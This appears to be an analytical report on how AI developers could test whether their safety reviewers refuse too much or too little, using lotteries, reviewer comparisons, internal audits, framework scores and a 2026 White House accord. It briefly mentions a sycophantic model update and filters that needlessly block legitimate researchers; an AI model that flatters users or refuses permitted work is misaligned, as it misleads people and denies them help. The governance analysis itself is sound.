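Freezes also make it possible to check whether some refusals were needed. Meta's freezes are short pauses, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), so most of the blocked changes can go ahead later. Someone could count how many of the changes held in December caused an outage after they were released in January. The count would be a little too low if engineers had fixed some of the changes during the freeze.

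An AI developer could do the same with small product changes, because it makes enough of them to learn which kinds cause trouble. But it has released far too few major models for a statistical estimate of their risks to be useful.

### Approving some refused cases at random

A lender can avoid relying on predictions by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. Karlan and Zinman ran such an experiment with a South African company that made small, short-term loans at high interest. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the sample was 787 rejected applicants whom a loan officer didn't consider "egregiously uncreditworthy". The company encouraged its loan officers to approve a randomly chosen group of them.

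J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that these loans made a profit, though much less than loans to more creditworthy applicants. If a lender sets its approval threshold to maximize profit, loans to the most promising applicants it refuses should roughly break even. The profit therefore suggests that the company had been too cautious for its own financial interest. It doesn't show that the borrowers benefited, and J-PAL also notes an increase in perceived stress.

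*Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a lender on the outskirts of Manila that approved some applicants at random as part of its ordinary business. The lender used a statistical model to sort applicants into creditworthy, uncreditworthy and marginal, then approved the marginal ones with a preset probability.

An AI developer could run a similar lottery for features that its reviewers have held back. Suppose reviewers hold back any feature with an estimated risk above 5%, and they estimate 8% for an assistant that rearranges people's calendars. If the worst likely result is a missed meeting, the developer could offer the feature to 1% of users who agree to try it, watch for complaints, and keep a way to switch it off. Features with a much higher estimated risk would stay out of the lottery, as the South African lender's worst applicants did.

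The developer has to choose randomly which features to test. If product managers picked them, they would choose the ones they were surest about, and the results wouldn't apply to the rest.

Like a small A/B test, a limited release can also miss rare harms.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Courts can't release defendants by lottery, but many assign cases to judges almost at random. Some judges are much more lenient than others, so they release people whom a stricter judge would have kept in jail. Researchers can see what those people did after release.

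Suppose three judges receive similar defendants. The strictest releases 60% of them, and 10% of those released commit a crime or miss their court date. The second releases 75%, with a misconduct rate of 13%, and the third releases 90%, with a rate of 16%. If the pattern continues, a judge who released everybody would see a rate of 18%, or 18 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants. The strictest judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 of those 60 commit misconduct. The other 12 cases would therefore have come from the 40 people that judge jailed, a rate of 30%.

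Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between New York City judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants, including those who stayed in jail. With these estimates, they found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates would remain between defendants who posed the same risk.

The method works less well if judges differ in whom they consider dangerous as well as in how strict they are. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions and concluded that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were signal. A lenient judge may therefore jail some people whom a strict judge would release.

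An AI developer could assign low-severity cases to review panels at random. Suppose two panels each get 200 features. The strict panel approves 120, of which 3 cause harm, and the lenient one approves 160, of which 7 do. The lenient panel's 40 extra approvals led to 4 extra harmful features, or 10%. If the developer tolerates harm from at most 5% of extra approvals, this suggests that the strict panel was right to refuse more. But the difference between 3 and 7 could easily be due to chance. Each panel would need roughly 4,000 features to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% harm rate among the extra approvals from a 5% rate.

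Courts have that many cases, but an AI developer usually won't have that many features. It may have enough suspended accounts, or enough applications from scientists for exemptions from its filters.

An AI developer could also use random assignment to test whether fear of blame is causing refusals. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks judges may have expected less serious consequences for mistakes because they could no longer be held solely responsible.

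A developer could randomly choose half of its borderline, low-severity files and attach a note telling reviewers that company policy favours approval at the level of risk they estimate. If reviewers approve many more of the files with the note but give similar risk estimates for both halves, their own thresholds were stricter than the company's.

### When the feared harm is catastrophic

Neither limited release nor random assignment to a lenient reviewer is acceptable if the feared harm is catastrophic or irreversible. A model that could help someone make a virus is dangerous even if only 1% of users have it, because a single user might be enough to cause the harm. Switching the model off afterwards wouldn't undo it. The South African lender could accept the risk of its experiment because the worst possible result was a few hundred small unpaid loans.

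The developer can still have two panels judge each dangerous case separately to see how often they disagree, as long as it follows the stricter verdict. It can also run experiments with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and learn a little from a rival's release of a similar model.

A developer can also check how risk estimates change after a refusal. If reviewers are calibrated, new evidence should raise some estimates and lower others, with an average change of about zero. Suppose a developer holds back ten models with an average estimated risk of 4%, and a year later independent assessors using better tests put the average at 1%. The first estimates were probably too high. An average of 8% would suggest that they were too low. Ten models is a very small sample, though, and the comparison is worthless if the new tests miss the same risks as the old ones.

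The developer can also measure what applicants lose when it refuses them, even if it can't measure the harm its refusals prevented. For example, a hospital that applied to use a withheld model can report what it wanted to do with the model and what it used instead. Such reports help estimate the loss from refusal, B in the threshold formula, but not the probability of harm.

### Waiting, pointless changes and abandoned ideas

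A developer can measure delay from its own records. For each project, it should log when the team submitted its file, when a reviewer first opened it, when reviewers asked the team for something, when the team answered, and when reviewers gave their verdict. If a file took 20 working days and reviewers worked on it for only 2 of them, the company may need more reviewers or more frequent meetings, and lowering its standards would hardly shorten the delay.

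DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide for software teams, suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need a manual sign-off. It warns against treating all changes equally. If low-risk features wait as long as high-risk ones, reviewers are spending time on low-risk features that they should spend on high-risk ones.

As with clinical trials, some of the time spent waiting for review doesn't delay the project, because something else would have held it up anyway. The log should therefore also record when the project was ready except for the review.

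Some of the changes that reviewers demand don't make anything safer. To find these, the developer can compare the reviewers' estimates of the probability of harm before and after each change. If they put the risk at 3% both before and after a team rewrote its user guide, the rewrite probably didn't reduce the risk. Reviewers who know about this measure may lower their second estimate to justify their request. To avoid this, a colleague who doesn't know which version came first could estimate the risk of both. A few changes are worth making even if they don't reduce risk, such as those needed to meet a legal duty to keep records.

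Projects that nobody proposes are the hardest to count. The developer could use an anonymous survey to ask staff about ideas they dropped because they expected trouble in review. Some of these will be bad ideas, and discouraging them is a benefit of having reviewers. An independent panel could judge the dropped ideas alongside submitted ones, without knowing which were which. If the panel approves most of the dropped ideas, review is deterring good work.

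When the developer changes its rules for only some teams, it can compare the number of proposals from those teams and the others before and after the change, as Berg did with mortgage defaults. Unlike a survey, this count doesn't depend on people's memories and grievances.

### Does outside approval make software safer?

The largest body of evidence on this kind of friction comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), with almost 1,000 respondents, found that people were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation required approval for significant changes from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved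 were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an earlier survey with more than 9,200 responses, also found that outside approval greatly slowed teams and made almost no difference to stability.

There are several reasons to distrust these correlations. DORA's performance groups depend partly on how quickly and how often teams release software, so the figure of 2.6 partly reflects the time approval takes. DORA also says that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If so, boards will be most common where software was already unreliable, and a board that prevents failures could appear to achieve nothing. A survey at one point in time cannot establish DORA's claim that more approvals "will make things worse".

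The 2014 survey found no practice, not even automated testing, that was strongly correlated with the rate of failed changes, so it is unsurprising that it found no benefit from approval boards. Its respondents also weren't a random sample. DORA's *Survey Questions* show that one question counted a manager as an "external body", so respondents could give the same answer whether approval came from a manager who replies within an hour or a committee that meets once a month.

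DORA offers a plausible explanation of how approvals could backfire. Slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together, and large releases are more likely to go wrong. DORA's 2019 data supported this. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for its sycophantic update, and larger batches make that kind of fault more likely.

The FCA (Financial Conduct Authority), a British regulator, used records as well as opinions to review technology changes at financial firms. It found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. This is also a correlation, but in the opposite direction from DORA's. Change advisory boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed from 2019, and at some firms they had rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). A board that rejects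 nothing can still cause needless delays. It may also deter bad proposals, which its approval rate wouldn't show.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that only 1.6% of changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency ones. Firms usually rush emergency changes, so we might expect those changes to fail more often if ordinary review prevented many failures. The regulator suggested that firms may take more care in an emergency.

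Newer surveys add little on safety. In *Compliance through Continuous Delivery*, Fenton (2025) surveyed 50 people in finance for Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code. The survey scored organisations only on speed. Those that needed one approval had median scores three times as high as those that needed six, and committees drawn from several departments did badly in every arrangement. The fastest arrangement had three approvals, from the team, its manager and then another department, so outside review doesn't have to be slow, though with so few respondents that ranking could be due to chance.

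DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and placed 17% of them in teams "constrained by process", which have stable systems but a lot of burnout, and whose work achieves little. It also associated the use of AI with faster releases and more failures. Reviewing everything by hand takes more work when releases are faster, but stopping is riskier when failures are more common.

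A large developer could get much better evidence by randomly assigning its own low-risk changes to review by either a committee or a colleague on the same team, then comparing failures and waiting times. If 1.6% of changes fail after a colleague's review and a committee would halve that rate, about 2,900 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that engineers at one large technology company submit tens of thousands of changes every day.

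### Fifteen held features

Suppose a developer randomly chooses 15 of the features its reviewers have held and gives each a limited release. One proves harmful, a rate of 7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 32%, so the sample is too small to show whether the rate among all held features is above or below a threshold of 5%.

Finding one harmful feature among 15 that were refused doesn't settle whether the reviewers were too cautious. A product manager may say that the other 14 refusals were needless, while a reviewer may say that the team was right because 7% is more than 5%. The chance of finding exactly one harmful feature in 15 is 13% if the true share of held features that are harmful is 1%, 37% if it is 5%, 23% if it is 15%, and 3% if it is 30%. The developer can be fairly confident that most held features aren't harmful, but it can't conclude much more from this result.

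The number of features it needs depends on how far the true share is from the threshold.

| Harmful features | Share | 95% interval | Compared with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 0.2% to 32% | Could be either side |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% | Above |
| 1 of 110 | 0.9% | 0.02% to 4.96% | Below |
| 54 of 810 | 6.7% | 5.0% to 8.6% | Just above |

If the share stayed at one in 15, the developer would need about 800 features. At 30 a year, that would take 27 years. But with a share so close to the threshold, refusing and releasing would be almost equally good choices, so getting the answer wrong would do little damage.

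If the lottery drew from every feature the reviewers held back, the 7% is an average over all of them. To test the reviewers' threshold, the developer should draw only from features that they barely refused.

The verdict also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. The table gives a needless refusal a weight of 1 and assumes that all 15 features would otherwise have been released to everyone.

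| Cost of a harmful release | Threshold | Cost of releasing all 15 | Cost of holding all 15 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4 | 14 | Release |
| 9 | 10% | 9 | 14 | Release |
| 14 | 6.7% | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 19 | 5% | 19 | 14 | Hold |
| 99 | 1% | 99 | 14 | Hold |

A manager who thinks a harmful feature is 9 times as bad as a needless refusal and a reviewer who thinks it is 19 times as bad can reach opposite conclusions from the same 15 results. The interval around the 7% is so wide that it includes the threshold for every ratio from about 2 to 1 up to nearly 600 to 1. More features would narrow it, but they wouldn't show which ratio to use.

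For features like these, the developer may not need to settle the question. Suppose it tries every held feature on 1% of users for a month, and delaying a sound feature does a tenth as much harm as refusing it. If fully releasing the harmful feature would do 19 units of harm, the trial does about 0.2, and delaying the 14 sound features adds 1.4. The total is 1.6, compared with 14 for holding everything and 19 for releasing everything. Even if the trial had only a 50% chance of exposing the harmful feature, the expected total would be about 11.

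## Who should check an AI developer's reviewers

Whoever plants the flaws, runs the lotteries and keeps the forecast logs can bias the results. For example, reviewers who choose which held features to release could pick the riskiest ones to make their refusals look justified.

| Who could do the measuring | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers | They know the cases and cost nothing extra | They would be marking their own work |
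| Internal auditors | They can see confidential material and report to the board | Few of them understand AI |
| A board committee | It can overrule managers | Members work part-time and depend on what staff tell them |
| An outside auditor | Auditors' careers don't depend on the company's managers | The company usually pays them and decides what they see |

Dividing the work is probably best. Reviewers would keep the log, internal auditors would run the tests and calculate the results, and the board committee would set the threshold. An outside auditor would repeat some of the tests.

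### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors, the third of the three lines, check whether the people who decide if a model is safe are using methods that work. They don't make that decision themselves. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argues that boards need this check because they get most of their information from senior managers. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks. The chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

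Auditors could recalculate a risk estimate themselves, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone notices. Schuett also suggests they could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. He cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 86% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update, auditors examining the model could have checked whether any test measured sycophancy. Those examining the systems could have checked whether anyone was monitoring conversations for signs of distress, and those examining governance could have established who had the power to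 stop the launch. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest. Model audits cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest.

### Cost, expertise and box-ticking

Cost is the weakest objection to an audit team. Schuett suggests starting with a chief auditor and two full-time staff, which is a small team for a company with thousands of employees. If each audit takes two people three weeks, the team could do about 15 a year.

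Schuett doubts that anyone has all the qualities needed to check an AI developer's reviewers, and suggests hiring both experienced auditors, who would be trained in AI, and AI governance experts, who would be trained in auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when necessary. An AI researcher who moves into audit shouldn't check safeguards that they recently helped design.

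Auditors may also check paperwork instead of safety. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it hadn't fixed security flaws it knew about. An auditor who read only the documents would have been reassured. Auditors therefore have good reason to plant flaws and interview staff as well as read policies.

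Yearly audits, which are usual for high-risk areas in other industries, may be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company releasing models at that pace would launch about three between audits. They suggest auditing fast-changing areas more often, and doing quick reviews in six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. More audits would take more of the safety staff's time, and Schuett accepts that auditors could delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks such delays would benefit society, but some would be needless.

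There is little evidence for internal audit, as with the three lines as a whole. The main argument for internal audit is that boards need information that hasn't passed through managers.

### What developers had promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, such as whether it defines the most risk the company will accept. A score of 25% means that the policy covers the point only partly, and 90% means that the coverage is comprehensive and detailed. Policies scored higher for wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider". Two researchers scored the policies first, and two others checked the scores.

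Anthropic did best overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. The table shows the scores for independent oversight.

| Type of oversight | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic and G42 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, seven companies 0% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | Nine companies 10% or less |
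| Outside audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | No firm promises |
| Staff who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia 50% | Anthropic and Meta 25%, seven companies 10% or less |

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Meta and Nvidia both have internal audit teams, according to Schuett, but scored zero for internal audit because their policies didn't commit those teams to checking how the company manages dangerous AI. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which is a reason for some caution about G42's high scores.

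Anthropic's scores are out of date because they cover its policy from May 2025. In that policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", but METR has since examined the reasoning behind Anthropic's risk ratings. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors didn't.

Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed their policies while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost points. DeepMind's policy had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but the new version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

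### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (the White House now lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in its place). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of checks:

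- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls
- an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

This goes well beyond the 2025 policies of most of the six companies. Only OpenAI had scored above 25% for a board risk committee. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

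The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

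A company could meet the first deadline by relabeling its existing safety staff. People who monitor models are themselves reviewers, so the company would still need someone to check them.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for those auditors to apply. An auditor who helps write the standards in January will be checking their own work.

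### Who sets the audit standard

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise even if one let its auditor examine everything and the other agreed on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of business ties, and independent checks on the auditors' work. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could benefit from such rules, but the criticism is sound. Coast, the ethics board that approved a fake device, was also paid by companies whose studies it reviewed.

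Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, so the people being audited will help decide what counts as a pass. They know the technology best, but they also have a reason to choose standards they already meet. Even a fully independent auditor may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

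*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government set the standards. Federal agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies would then no longer set the standards they are judged by. But examiners who are blamed only for missing disasters could push for too much caution, just as banks sometimes report harmless transactions as suspicious to avoid being penalized for missing a crime.

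### Would anyone notice too much caution?

Most of these checks would reveal only hazards that reviewers missed. An auditor who asks only whether a filter stops dangerous requests won't notice the biologists it wrongly blocks.

The accord's four layers don't include a count of needless refusals, though companies could add one to the standards due in January. The 2025 scoring by Stelling and colleagues doesn't include one either. It covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks, so a company wouldn't lose points for refusing sound projects.

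Internal auditors could do better at catching too much caution if the board asked them to. Schuett says they should report unnecessary practices as well as inadequate ones. But of the four kinds of flaw he tells them to look for, only misjudgments of how likely or severe a risk is could reveal too much caution. The other three are overlooked risks, risks that staff wrongly accept, and risks that staff don't reduce enough.

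Auditors also can't judge whether reviewers are too strict if the company hasn't decided how much risk it will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining that limit in terms outsiders could check. The board should set the limit, because reviewers and product managers each have reasons to prefer a different one.

### A yearly report for the board

A board could ask internal audit for a two-page report each year with eight numbers. The table lists the numbers, what they could reveal, and how people could manipulate them.

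| Figure | What it could reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws that reviewers found | Missed hazards | Plant easy flaws or warn the reviewers |
| Objections that managers overruled, and what happened next | Missed hazards | Persuade reviewers to drop an objection before anyone logs it |
| Harm rate among projects that barely passed | Either error | Record a low risk for the worst projects, so they don't count as borderline |
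| Minor incidents that reviewers forecast, compared with those that happened | Either error | Forecast mostly things that are easy to predict |
| Share of cases on which two teams disagreed | Unreliable judgement | Choose obvious cases or let the teams talk |
| Harm rate among held features chosen by lottery for a limited release | Needless refusals | Label safe features as too dangerous for the lottery |
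| Share of legitimate requests that filters blocked, by field | Needless refusals | Count only the users who appealed |
| Working days that projects lost only because of review | Needless delay | Reject files as incomplete, so the clock starts late |

The harm rates for approved and held projects are most useful when considered together. Suppose the board sets a 5% harm threshold for features, and the lottery includes only those that reviewers barely refused. The harm rate should be slightly below 5% for features that barely passed and slightly above 5% for those in the lottery. If both rates are about 1%, the reviewers are too cautious, and if both are about 15%, they aren't cautious enough.

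Most of these numbers will be small, so the report should give counts, such as "1 of 15", instead of percentages, such as "7%", and add up several years of results. It should also separate minor harms from severe ones. For catastrophic risks, the board needs the reviewers' full reasoning and an outside critique of it, such as METR's.

Several of the tricks in the table work only if the people being measured control the sample. Internal audit should therefore choose the planted flaws, the cases for two teams and the features for the lottery. It should also use written rules to decide which features are too dangerous for the lottery. The board shouldn't tie reviewers' bonuses to any of the figures, because a reviewer who earns more for shorter delays has a reason to approve bad projects.

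The auditors can also compare a random sample of log entries with the original emails and files. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one altered entry if staff have altered 10% of the entries, but a 45% chance if they have altered 2%. Sampling the log can't reveal objections that nobody recorded, so the auditors should also ask reviewers in private whether anyone talked them out of an objection.
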